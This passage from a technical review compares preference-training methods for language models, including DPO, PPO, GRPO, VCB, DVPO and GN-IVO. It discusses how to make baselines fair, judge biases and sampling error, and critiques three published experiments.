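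Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, attributes about 9 points to online training and about 1 point to the choice of loss. The larger figure comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, where a version of GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO scored 49.1%. Those methods also differ in their losses and in how they use rewards, so the 9 points don't measure the effect of online training alone. On MATH, the five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of one another. On GSM8K, none of 19 modified DPO losses significantly beat the original, with five runs of each.

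Lambert summarises several such comparisons by placing DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, and considers data more important than the algorithm. Fixed answers can also work well if the pairs are well chosen. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly released models, were trained on pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one the rejected answer. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that some of the arguments against DPO don't apply to other losses that use fixed data.

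A method that trains on fixed answers, such as VCB, should therefore be compared with DPO trained on those same answers. If a method keeps sampling, the comparison should also include DPO trained on fresh answers. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) does something similar in a simple decision problem. Its method learns from new rewards as well as existing preferences, so the paper gives DPO an online stage too.

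### Match the answers per prompt

A method that trains on 16 scored answers per prompt gets more information from the reward model than DPO, which trains on two. This favours VCB, GRPO and other methods that use groups. DPO can use the larger sample by pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for chat. If scores follow a normal distribution, two random answers differ by an average of 1.1 standard deviations, and the best and worst of eight by 2.8. The wider gap makes noise in the reward model less likely to determine which answer is labelled as better.

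DPO may not need to train on every sampled answer. In their mathematics experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues found little difference between using one random pair of right and wrong answers and using every such pair.

### Give each method the same tuning effort

Poor tuning usually hurts PPO most because PPO has more settings to get wrong. Xu and colleagues' 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory APPS problems before PPO training. After PPO training with a batch size of 64, it solved only 18.0%, and a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that PPO damages the model. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%.

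Xu and colleagues tuned DPO's hyperparameters less thoroughly. They fixed the learning rate, varied the batch size, and tried three values of $\beta$. Across those three values, DPO's dialogue score ranged only from 0.597 to 0.611, well below PPO's 0.718.

Giving every method identical settings is not fair either. Li used $\beta=0.1$ for both DPO and SimPO, a variant that divides an answer's log-probability by its length. In a 200-token answer, the same change in log-probability counts 1/200 as much in SimPO's loss as in DPO's. SimPO came last among the main methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, but neither result shows how it would perform with its best settings.

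Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) set a better example in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each direct method. They also added a $\beta$ to two methods that lacked one, which improved both. After this tuning, no method clearly beat DPO, including NCA, which had beaten it on reasoning tasks in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They did not test PPO.

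Equal effort also means running the same number of trials for each method and choosing each method's best run on separate validation prompts. If noise gives each measured win rate a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 24 equally good runs will look almost 3 points better, on average, than the best of four.

### Compare at equal compute

Giving every method the same number of updates favours those that do more work per update, such as PPO, methods with large groups, and tree search. A fairer budget counts the resources used to generate and score answers, train any reward or value model, and do any tuning. It also counts the work of generating a fixed dataset if the experimenter has to do it, although that work can be divided among several methods that use the dataset.

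Too much training can make DPO worse, so training for each method should be allowed to stop at the best validation checkpoint, even if some of the compute budget is left. Plotting scores against total compute also shows whether a method that needs less compute leads at first and one that needs more overtakes it later.

### Compare at equal KL divergence

The same $\beta$ doesn't keep two methods equally close to the reference model. VCB's penalty, for example, varies in strength from prompt to prompt. Xu and colleagues' PPO gradually updated its reference model, so its penalty allowed more movement from the starting point than the same $\beta$ would with a fixed reference. To measure closeness directly, one can sample answers from each trained policy and average their log-ratios against the original reference model.

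A policy that moves further from the reference model usually gets a higher reward score, so comparing methods at different distances at first favours the less constrained one. Beyond some point, the true quality of the answers stalls or falls as the policy keeps moving. This over-optimisation affects DPO as well as methods with an explicit reward model.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured over-optimisation in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that summarised Reddit posts. They used a "golden" reward model in place of human judges, both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the results. With weak regularisation ($\beta=0.01$), DPO's win rate peaked after training on 30–40% of the data and then fell, while the KL divergence kept growing. Adding supervised training on the preferred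 answers, as offline VPO does in practice, did not prevent this.

Their explanation starts from the DPO loss near the beginning of training. If $\rho$ is the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected answers, the loss for a pair is approximately

$$\log 2-\frac{\beta\rho}{2}+\frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

The middle term widens the gap, and the last term limits it. The last term pushes the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty would when the answers are sampled from the current policy. When the answers are a fixed set from the reference model, it does so only while the policy is still close to that model.

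Nguyen and colleagues therefore give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate, and cap the weights. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers from 71.1% to 74.0%, with GPT-4 as judge.

Fisch and colleagues prove that increasing $\beta$ can't always solve the problem. Their proof works even if the reference model can give every answer, unlike Xu and colleagues' three-answer example. It assumes that each answer appears in only one pair and that training can set every answer's probability separately. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum as the probabilities of the rejected answers approach zero, even if almost all of the probability goes to answers outside the dataset. A larger $\beta$ slows this process but doesn't change the end result.

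Real models share weights between answers, so they may behave better than the proof suggests, but the effect occurs in small networks. Xu and colleagues trained such networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each. DPO raised the probability of one answer that its data didn't include from 0.11 to 0.23.

In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a language model has to write audio settings in a strict format. At low $\beta$, DPO made the model worse at keeping to the format, while GRPO produced valid output every time, even without a KL penalty. However, GRPO received a reward of −1 for any format error, a direct signal that DPO lacked.

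Best-of-N sampling provides a useful reference point for plots of win rate against KL divergence. It draws $N$ answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward score. As *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes, its KL divergence is at most

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N=16$, the limit on the divergence is 1.84. If there are no ties, the best of 16 answers outscores another random answer from the reference model with probability 16/17, or 94%. A trained policy with a larger divergence and a lower win rate on the same reward model is less efficient than best-of-16 in improvement per unit of divergence, though once trained it needs only one answer per prompt.

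Methods shouldn't be compared only at equal KL divergence. The divergence adds up over tokens, so longer answers tend to increase it, and it counts harmless changes of style along with damaging changes. A user may also prefer the better model however far it has moved from the reference model. A fair comparison would therefore report both the full curve of performance against KL divergence and each method's best result.

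### Choose measures that training did not target

The score from the training reward model shows how well a method optimised for that model's reward, which may not match how good the answers are. Scoring the answers with a different reward model is better, but that model may have the same biases, especially if both were trained on similar data.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two methods depended on the judge. According to a reward model, DPO with a length penalty beat the dataset's preferred answers 83.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for ordinary DPO. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rates were 58.0% and 71.1% respectively.

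Most comparisons therefore use a language model as judge. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard does the same with 500 harder prompts and answers from an older GPT-4 model. MT-Bench grades each model's answers on their own. It has only 80 two-turn questions, so a few of them can noticeably change the average grade.

Judges tend to prefer long answers, which favours methods that exploit the same bias in a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers grow longer during online chat training for this reason, and chose their checkpoints by a reward adjusted for length. AlpacaEval 2's length-corrected win rate estimates what the result would be if both answers were the same length. It can't remove other stylistic biases, so the comparison should also report the average answer length.

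Lambert also notes that GPT-4 gives higher scores to text like its own. When it judges models trained on its own ratings, such as those in UltraFeedback, it therefore favours the method that best reproduces the preferences in those ratings. Using a judge from another model family makes the test less circular. Changing the judge within a family can also reverse the result. On Arena-Hard, Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO beat GRPO by 60.1 to 55.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge but lost by 50.4 to 54.3 with GPT-4o.

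A model's win rate can also rise while its other abilities decline. With GPT-4o as judge, the 8-billion-parameter model trained by online DPO on chat prompts scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 43.5% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH500 had fallen from 47.4% to 35.0%. A comparison of chat training should therefore include tests of knowledge or reasoning.

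Some judges favour whichever answer they read first. To control for this, Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. On 100 dialogue prompts, PPO won 42% of comparisons with DPO, tied 28% and lost 30%.

Human judges gave a similar result, with PPO winning 45% of comparisons, tying 26% and losing 29%. They agreed with GPT-4 on 60% of comparisons, against about 35% expected by chance at these rates. GPT-4 was therefore a useful substitute for human judges on average, but a poor predictor of their judgement on any one pair.

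### Calculate the sampling error

Score each prompt +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If $w$ is the share of wins and $l$ the share of losses, the average score is the margin, $w-l$. The average squared score is $w+l$, so the variance is $w+l-(w-l)^2$. Over $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of the margin is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{n}}.$$

With 500 prompts, 40% wins and 30% losses, the margin is 10 points and the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.70-0.01)/500}=0.037$, or 3.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so the true margin could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points.

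On Xu and colleagues' 100 dialogue prompts, PPO led DPO by 12 points, plus or minus 16, with GPT-4 as the judge. That test alone can't rule out that DPO was as good as PPO or slightly better. Reducing the uncertainty to plus or minus 5 points would take about 1,100 prompts. These margins don't include the variation that would come from training the two models again.

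## Three experiments that trained a value-based method, PPO and DPO side by side

The papers that introduced VCB, DVPO and GN-IVO each compare the new method with PPO and DPO and report that it did best. Sampling error could explain some of the leads but not others, and each study has at least one weak or mismatched baseline.

### VCB: the same answers with and without their scores

Mao and colleagues' experiment, published in 2024, used Pythia 2.8B, a model far weaker than those in use now. The two tasks were chat, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (AnthropicHH), and summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR). VCB trained on reward scores, while DPO trained on pairs ranked by those scores. Each method made one pass through the data.

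Because VCB and DPO used the same starting model, answers and reward model, the comparison is a fairly direct test of whether using the size of the reward gap helps. It does not show how VCB compares with DPO trained on the original human labels.

| Judge | Task | VCB wins (%) | Ties (%) | DPO wins (%) | VCB's margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reward model | AnthropicHH | 58.7 | – | 41.3 | 17.4 |
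| | TL;DR | 56.4 | – | 43.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4 | AnthropicHH | | | | 6.5 |
| | TL;DR | | | | 20.9 |
| Human | AnthropicHH | 37.5 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| | TL;DR | 45.5 | 26.0 | 28.5 | 17.0 |

Two PhD students made the human judgements without knowing which model had written each answer. The paper mentions a sample of 100 prompts, but it reports percentages ending in .5, which require more than 100 judgements per task. So each student probably judged 100 pairs for each task.

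The sampling error depends on how often the students agreed. The standard error of the AnthropicHH margin would be 5.8 points if their 200 judgements were independent, and 8.2 points if they always agreed, because the judgements would then be worth only 100 independent ones. Either way, the 7-point lead could easily be chance. On TL;DR the standard error is between 6.0 and 8.4 points, so the 17-point lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

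The reward-model results are the least convincing of the three. The public model used as judge has the same architecture as the training reward model, and its training data included both datasets. The two models probably share some biases, and VCB fits its policy closely to the training reward model. This could explain why VCB's margin on AnthropicHH was 17.4 points with the reward model as judge but about 7 with GPT-4 or people. It can't explain the TL;DR results, where VCB's margin was larger with GPT-4 and the students as judges than with the reward model.

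Mao and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the accuracy of their training reward model, which matched human preferences on 73.3% of TL;DR pairs and 67.8% of AnthropicHH pairs. This is plausible, since VCB relies on the scores more heavily than DPO does. But TL;DR also had twice as many answers per prompt, a higher learning rate, and much shorter answers.

They also tested the TL;DR models on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset without further training. VCB won 54.3% of comparisons with DPO, tied 7.9% and lost 37.8%. The 16.5-point margin is close to its margins on Reddit posts, so VCB's advantage in summarisation does not seem limited to the kind of text it trained on.

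Reward sizes may not be the only reason for VCB's lead over DPO. VCB also gives extra weight to the worst-fitting pairs, which improved its results when GPT-4 was the judge, and Mao and colleagues did not test DPO with similar weighting. They also tried several KL penalty strengths for VCB and found that 0.05 worked best on AnthropicHH. DPO appears to have used the same value, which may not be the best one for DPO.

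VCB's lead over PPO was much larger. With the reward model as judge, it won 77.8% of comparisons on AnthropicHH and 78.4% on TL;DR. But this unusual version of PPO sampled 8 or 16 answers to each prompt and learned only from the best one, while ordinary PPO also learns from poor answers. Mao and colleagues suggest this difference and PPO's instability as reasons for its weak results. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how VCB would perform against a well-run PPO.

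### DVPO: a DPO baseline that seems to come from another paper

The 2026 version of the DVPO paper, by Huang and colleagues, compares DVPO with PPO and DPO on two instruction-tuned models. The table shows win rates in per cent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for length.

| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | PPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 16.3 | 19.4 | 24.7 |
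| | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.80 | 19.62 | 27.43 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 36.3 | 39.2 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.32 | 34.98 | 42.59 |

DVPO has the highest score in every row. It leads DPO by 6.6 to 8.4 points on Arena-Hard but by 0.6 to 2.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. The published results have no error bars. If two models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 2.2 to 2.5 points. The real figure is probably a little lower because both models answer the same prompts. Even so, the AlpacaEval 2 results don't show that DVPO is better than DPO.

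#### Where the DPO scores come from

The DPO scores match those that *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports for its own DPO models: 16.3% on Arena-Hard and 26.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral, and 32.6% and 40.3% with Llama. The MT-Bench scores also match, to the one decimal place that *SimPO* gives. Huang and colleagues use stars to mark figures taken from elsewhere, but the DPO rows have none. Six matching scores are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so Huang and colleagues probably copied these results rather than training DPO themselves.

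If so, DPO learned from different labels than the other baselines. Meng and colleagues had each starting model write five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, then used PairRM to pick the best and worst. Huang and colleagues supervised their other baselines with a scalar reward model. The choice of labelling model matters, because Meng and colleagues report that DPO-style training improved significantly when they replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model. However, they tuned the borrowed DPO baseline thoroughly.

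Mixing sources also causes problems with MT-Bench. The first version of the DVPO paper, *Lean and Mean* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lists scores of 6.60 for the starting Mistral model and 6.30 for the DPO model, so DPO appears to have made the model worse. In Meng and colleagues' own tests, DPO slightly improved the same starting model, from 6.2 to 6.3 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and from 7.5 to 7.6 with GPT-4. The choice of judge changed the DPO model's score by 1.3 points, far more than DVPO's apparent lead of 0.49.

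Arena-Hard scores depend on the judge too. *SimPO* used GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's default at the time. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) reports Arena-Hard results that differ significantly from those in *SimPO*, and attributes the difference to using GPT-4o as the judge. Huang and colleagues used a GPT-4o model to judge the win-rate tests in their 2025 DVPO paper. If they also used it for Arena-Hard, their DVPO scores are not comparable with the DPO scores they borrowed.

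Scores for the same model can also differ between papers. The 2025 DVPO paper lists Llama 3 8B Instruct at 22.92% on AlpacaEval 2 before any preference training, while Meng and colleagues list it at 26.0%. That 3-point gap is larger than DVPO's lead over DPO on the same benchmark.

#### Why the two benchmarks disagree

On both models, PPO beat DPO on Arena-Hard and lost to it on AlpacaEval 2. Answer length is a likely reason. AlpacaEval 2's win rate is corrected for length, while Meng and colleagues note that the version of Arena-Hard they used has no length penalty and may favour long answers. They saw the same pattern with CPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. On Mistral, CPO beat DPO on Arena-Hard (22.6% to 16.3%) but lost to it on AlpacaEval 2 (23.8% to 26.8%). CPO's answers were on average about 50% longer than SimPO's.

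DVPO's lead over DPO is also much larger on Arena-Hard, so part of it may come from longer answers. Whether DVPO beats methods that train on fixed pairs depends on the benchmark. SimPO, which Meng and colleagues trained on the same pairs as their DPO models, beat DVPO on AlpacaEval 2, with 32.1% for Mistral and 44.7% for Llama, but scored below it on Arena-Hard, with 21.0% and 33.8%.

#### DVPO against PPO

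The comparison with PPO is better controlled, because Huang and colleagues ran both methods. DVPO led by 7.6 to 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, more than three standard errors. On Arena-Hard it led by 5.3 points with Mistral (about two standard errors) and 2.9 with Llama (about one). The AlpacaEval 2 gaps are too large for the choice of prompts to explain, though another training run might give different results.

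PPO may not have been at its best. Huang and colleagues gave PPO and DVPO the same hyperparameters, which they considered fair. But PPO also has to train a critic, so settings that suit DVPO may not suit PPO. The 2025 version of their paper lists a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, four passes over each batch of answers and a batch size of 8. Even if that is 8 per GPU, the total across eight GPUs is only 64. With a batch size of 64, Xu and colleagues' PPO did badly on programming problems until they normalised its advantages.

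The 2025 version also describes standardising DVPO's values within each batch. It doesn't list a similar step for PPO, though PPO code often includes one.

Another sign that PPO was weak is that the PPO model in the 2026 paper scored slightly lower on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 than the ReMax model in the 2025 paper, which was also based on Mistral 7B Instruct. The ReMax model scored 21.9% on Arena-Hard and 20.55% on AlpacaEval 2.

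#### Starting from base models

Huang and colleagues started their other experiment from base models, which have had no instruction tuning. They used 30% of UltraFeedback for supervised fine-tuning, 50% to train the reward or value model, and 20% to train the policy. PPO and DVPO started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same split, so this is the cleanest comparison in the paper.

| Model | Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
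|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning only | 4.87 | 10.3 | 9.79 |
| | PPO | 4.98 | 11.7 | 11.14 |
| | DVPO | 5.01 | 11.8 | 11.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuning only | 5.22 | 10.4 | 8.19 |
| | PPO | 5.33 | 13.5 | 11.54 |
| | DVPO | 5.73 | 15.1 | 12.33 |

At 8 billion parameters, PPO and DVPO perform almost equally. At 3 billion, DVPO leads by 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and 0.8 on AlpacaEval 2, both less than one standard error. It also leads by 0.40 points on MT-Bench, but Meng and colleagues found that this benchmark separates methods poorly and that small differences on it may be random. These results support the claim that DVPO can match PPO, but not that it is better.

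For the 8-billion-parameter model, the text gives DVPO's improvement over fine-tuning as 0.2 points on MT-Bench and 1.74 on AlpacaEval 2, but the scores in the table give improvements of 0.14 and 1.54. These errors don't change the conclusion.

This table omits DPO, which could have been a strong competitor. Meng and colleagues also started from the Llama 3 8B base model, and DPO raised their model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 6.2% to 18.2%. In Huang and colleagues' study, PPO and DVPO raised the win rate by only 1.4 and 1.5 points. These gains are not directly comparable, because the studies used different fine-tuning data and Meng and colleagues had much more preference data for training the policy. Still, a DPO run on Huang and colleagues' own data would have shown whether either PPO or DVPO was worth the added complexity.

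The 2025 version also used GPT-4o to compare answers to held-out UltraFeedback prompts. Its published example, a prompt asking for a comparison of the *Harry Potter* and *Percy Jackson* books, shows how lenient such a judge can be. GPT-4o gave the fine-tuned and PPO models 3 out of 5, citing inaccuracies. It gave DVPO 5 out of 5 for "expert knowledge", although DVPO's answer set *Harry Potter* in a parallel universe instead of Britain.

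### GN-IVO: more answers per prompt than PPO or DPO

Choi and colleagues compared GN-IVO with online DPO, PPO, the critic-free methods RLOO and GRPO, and two value-based methods, DRO and OREO. Every method trained on newly generated answers, so the comparison avoids the usual mismatch, in which DPO trains on fixed data and reinforcement learning trains on new answers.

PPO, DRO and OREO generated one answer per prompt, online DPO generated two, and RLOO, GRPO and GN-IVO each generated the same larger number. GN-IVO therefore received several times as many reward scores as PPO for the same number of prompts, which makes RLOO and GRPO its fairest baselines.

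#### Writing tasks

The table gives average reward scores when the model always picks its most probable next token. Qwen is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Assistant, Qwen | Summarisation, Qwen | Assistant, Llama | Summarisation, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 0.875 | 1.393 | 0.867 | 2.807 |
| DRO | 1 | 1.174 | 1.831 | 1.317 | 3.104 |
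| OREO | 1 | 0.721 | 1.633 | 0.881 | 2.715 |
| Online DPO | 2 | 1.271 | 0.998 | 1.064 | 2.907 |
| RLOO | Group | 1.120 | 2.466 | 1.528 | 3.181 |
| GRPO | Group | 1.594 | 1.151 | 2.013 | 2.337 |
| GN-IVO | Group | 1.650 | 2.418 | 3.370 | 3.347 |

GN-IVO beat PPO and online DPO in all four columns. RLOO beat GN-IVO on summarisation with Qwen, both in these results and when the models sampled three answers per prompt (2.423 against 2.359). On the third task, writing prompts for an image generator, GN-IVO scored 0.383 with Qwen and 0.384 with Llama, slightly ahead of online DPO's 0.381 and 0.372.

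GN-IVO beat every baseline by a large margin only on the assistant task with Llama, where it scored 3.370 and GRPO scored 2.013. On the same task with Qwen, it beat GRPO by only 0.056. Leads this small are hard to interpret because each score is the best of three training runs, chosen on the test set. If results are normally distributed across runs, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which favours methods whose results vary more. The standard deviations in the published table don't show how much training runs vary, because they describe repeated sampling from one trained model.

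RLOO and GRPO are similar algorithms, yet their results differ widely. With Qwen, GRPO was 0.47 points ahead of RLOO on the assistant task and 1.3 points behind on summarisation. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of the difference. But if such similar methods can differ this much, tuning and implementation could also explain many of the smaller gaps in the table.

The scores also come from the same reward functions the methods trained on. For the assistant task, the reward was the average score from two small GPT-2 models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Neither human judges nor a separate language model compared the outputs, and the table does not show how far each policy moved from its starting point.

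#### DRO and OREO against PPO and DPO

These results compare DRO with PPO and DPO, which Richemond and colleagues had not done. DRO scored higher than PPO in all six combinations of model and writing task, and both used one answer per prompt. It scored higher than online DPO in three combinations and lower in the other three. This is a respectable result for a method designed for fixed datasets, especially since online DPO learned from two answers per prompt.

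OREO, which adds a value at every token, scored lower than DRO in all six combinations. It beat PPO in three of them and online DPO in only one, summarisation with Qwen. Choi and colleagues suggest that its value network was inaccurate at individual tokens and that this harmed the policy's training. OREO had beaten DPO on mathematics in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but those models trained on existing answers, the setting OREO was designed for.

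#### Mathematics

In the mathematics experiment, Choi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset, rewarding correct final answers and use of the required format. They tested the models on AMC 2023, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

One problem is worth 3.3 points on either AIME test and 2.5 on AMC. A plain average over the five tests gives each of these small tests as much weight as OlympiadBench, which has about 675 problems. The table therefore shows both the average accuracy and roughly how many of the 1,047 problems each model solved, calculated from the published percentages and the usual test sizes. Each model had one attempt at each problem.

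| Method | Llama, average (%) | Llama, problems solved | Qwen, average (%) | Qwen, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.4 | 187 | 29.4 | 358 |
| Fine-tuning on the better of two answers | 14.9 | 187 | 32.7 | 379 |
| Online DPO | 13.2 | 181 | 30.8 | 352 |
| PPO | 13.8 | 177 | 29.5 | 367 |
| DRO | 12.9 | 178 | 31.4 | 372 |
| OREO | 14.4 | 188 | 30.3 | 376 |
| RLOO | 17.1 | 208 | 32.6 | 378 |
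| GRPO | 17.8 | 213 | 32.4 | 380 |
| GN-IVO | 19.8 | 209 | 35.4 | 393 |

GN-IVO has higher average accuracy than every baseline on both models, but GRPO solved slightly more problems in total with Llama. On that model, GN-IVO solved three more AMC problems and one more AIME problem than GRPO, which raised its average, but ten fewer OlympiadBench problems. With Qwen, GN-IVO solved about 13 more problems than GRPO, a gain of 1.2 percentage points with a standard error of up to 2.1 points.

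With three sampled attempts at each problem, Qwen solved 40.0% of AIME 2024 and 23.3% of AIME 2025 after GN-IVO training, compared with 36.6% and 16.6% after RLOO. The differences are one problem on AIME 2024 and two on AIME 2025. The Llama model trained with PPO solved one AIME 2025 problem with a single attempt at each problem but none with three sampled attempts, which shows how noisy results on such small tests are.

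Llama solved fewer problems after training with PPO, DRO or online DPO than it did before. Choi and colleagues attribute the poor results of PPO, DRO and OREO to their value networks. But these three methods also used only one answer per prompt, and online DPO did poorly without a value network. The three methods that clearly improved Llama all used larger groups of answers per prompt. Running PPO with as many answers per prompt as GN-IVO would show whether the value network or the smaller number of answers caused its poor result.

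In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, PPO with one answer per prompt raised the same Qwen model's accuracy by 16 points. Those experiments used different training data and prompts and a partly different set of benchmarks, but a gain that large suggests that PPO can do much better than it did here. GN-IVO's lead over PPO is therefore weaker evidence for GN-IVO than its smaller lead over GRPO.

### What each study held equal

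The DVPO column covers the instruction-tuned models and assumes that the DPO results came from Meng and colleagues.

| | VCB | DVPO | GN-IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Same for all | Same for all | Same for all |
| Source of labels | One reward model for all | Different for DPO | Same reward function for all |
| Training answers | Same stored answers for VCB and DPO, new ones for PPO | New for DVPO and PPO, stored for DPO | New for all |
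| Answers per prompt | 8 or 16 for all, but PPO kept only the best | Five for DPO, of which it used two; not matched with the others | One for PPO, DRO and OREO; two for DPO; equal groups for the rest |
| Tuning | KL strength chosen for VCB and apparently shared with DPO | Same settings for DVPO and PPO, separate tuning for DPO | Same group size for GN-IVO, RLOO and GRPO |
| Final measure | Reward model, GPT-4 and people | Language-model judges, possibly different for DPO | Training reward for writing, correct answers for mathematics |
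| Variation between training runs | Not reported | Not reported | Three runs for writing, with the best one in the results table |

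## Measuring stability and cost

Huang and colleagues recommend DVPO for its stability and low computing requirements as well as its win rates. "Stability" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own measurement.

| Problem | How to measure it | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Results differ between random seeds | Repeat the whole run with new seeds and report the spread of final scores | Three seeds for GN-IVO's writing tasks and five for Li's DPO variants, but single runs or no count in most papers |
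| The policy collapses during a run | Track held-out scores and answer length, and report the share of runs that fail | PPO on long reasoning, GRPO with noisy rewards |
| Results depend heavily on settings | Retrain across a wide range of each setting | Learning rates for DRO, KL strengths for DVPO |
| The policy gets worse with long training | Train well past the best score and report the fall | DPO in several studies, VPO in one |

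A random seed fixes the chance events in training, such as the order of the prompts and the choice of sampled tokens.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *DVPO*, tested a cautious form of PPO that always uses the lowest of several value estimates. Its training loss was stable and its reward looked promising, but on unfamiliar tasks it often wrote long, incoherent answers. (Their own method, Distributional Value Modeling, shares its initials with Huang and colleagues' DVPO but is a different method.)

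### What three runs can show

Choi and colleagues plot the mean and standard deviation of the reward over three seeds for each writing task with Llama-3.2-3B. These curves are better evidence than their results table, which lists only the best of the three runs.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation ranges from about half to six times the measured value. For two methods with the same spread, the means must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. When shaded bands of one standard deviation only just separate, the means are about two standard deviations apart, which is not quite enough.

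Three runs are too few to measure how often a method collapses. A method that collapses in one run out of five has a 51% chance of completing three runs without collapsing. Ruling out a collapse rate above 10% with 95% confidence would take 29 runs without a collapse.

### How a PPO critic fails

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics that needs long reasoning. A program gave each answer +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. With ordinary PPO, the answers soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. Yuan and colleagues trace this to two faults in the critic.

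One fault in PPO is poor initial values. The critic often starts as a copy of a reward model, which was trained to score only complete answers and tends to give unfinished text a low score, especially near the beginning. The critic's values therefore rise along the answer, so every token appears to be an improvement.

Suppose the policy is right half the time, so the true value is 0 throughout, but the critic's values climb evenly from −1 to 0 over 100 tokens. Each token then seems to add 0.01. Generalized advantage estimation sums these gains over the current and later tokens, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ per token. At the usual $\lambda=0.95$, the earliest tokens get an average advantage of about 0.2 instead of 0.

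The example also suggests why answers get shorter. Halfway through, the critic's value is −0.5. If the policy stopped there and was still right half the time, its average reward would be 0, so stopping would have an advantage of 0.5. Continuing would have an advantage of only 0.18, because the critic's value estimate after the next token is still too low.

The other fault is that the reward signal fades. The same $\lambda$ is used to compute the critic's training targets, so the weight of the final reward falls to 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end and to almost nothing for one 1,000 places before it. The targets for early tokens then consist almost entirely of the critic's own predictions for later tokens.

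Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) addresses both faults. Before policy training, a fixed policy generates answers and the critic learns to predict their actual rewards. The critic keeps updating during policy training with $\lambda=1$, so every token's target is the final reward. The policy's advantages use a $\lambda$ slightly below 1 to limit noise.

| Method | Accuracy on AIME problems (%) |
|---|---|
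| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO without separate $\lambda$ values | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

The 29.4% run matches a run with $\lambda=1$ for both networks on three of four published scores, so it is probably the same run. If so, the 12.5-point gap between it and full VC-PPO comes from noise in the policy's advantages, not from a fading reward. The table doesn't separate the effects of the two critic repairs, because no run leaves out only the pretraining. Together, the two repairs account for most of the improvement over PPO.

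After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was highest with 100 steps of critic pretraining, at 30.1%, compared with 20.6% with 50 steps and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted in the longest run. Such errors matter more in DVPO, because its frozen value model keeps them throughout policy training. DVPO's one-step targets are also equivalent to $\lambda=0$, the setting at which the signal fades most. This fading is probably less harmful in chat, where Huang and colleagues limit answers to 1,024 tokens, than in long reasoning.

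VC-PPO therefore supports pretraining a critic. But neither paper compares a frozen critic with an updated one that had the same pretraining, so the effect of freezing is unknown.

### When one value per prompt works better

OREO scored lower than DRO, which Choi and colleagues attributed to inaccurate token-level values. A simple calculation shows how accurate a token-level critic must be to outperform one value per prompt.

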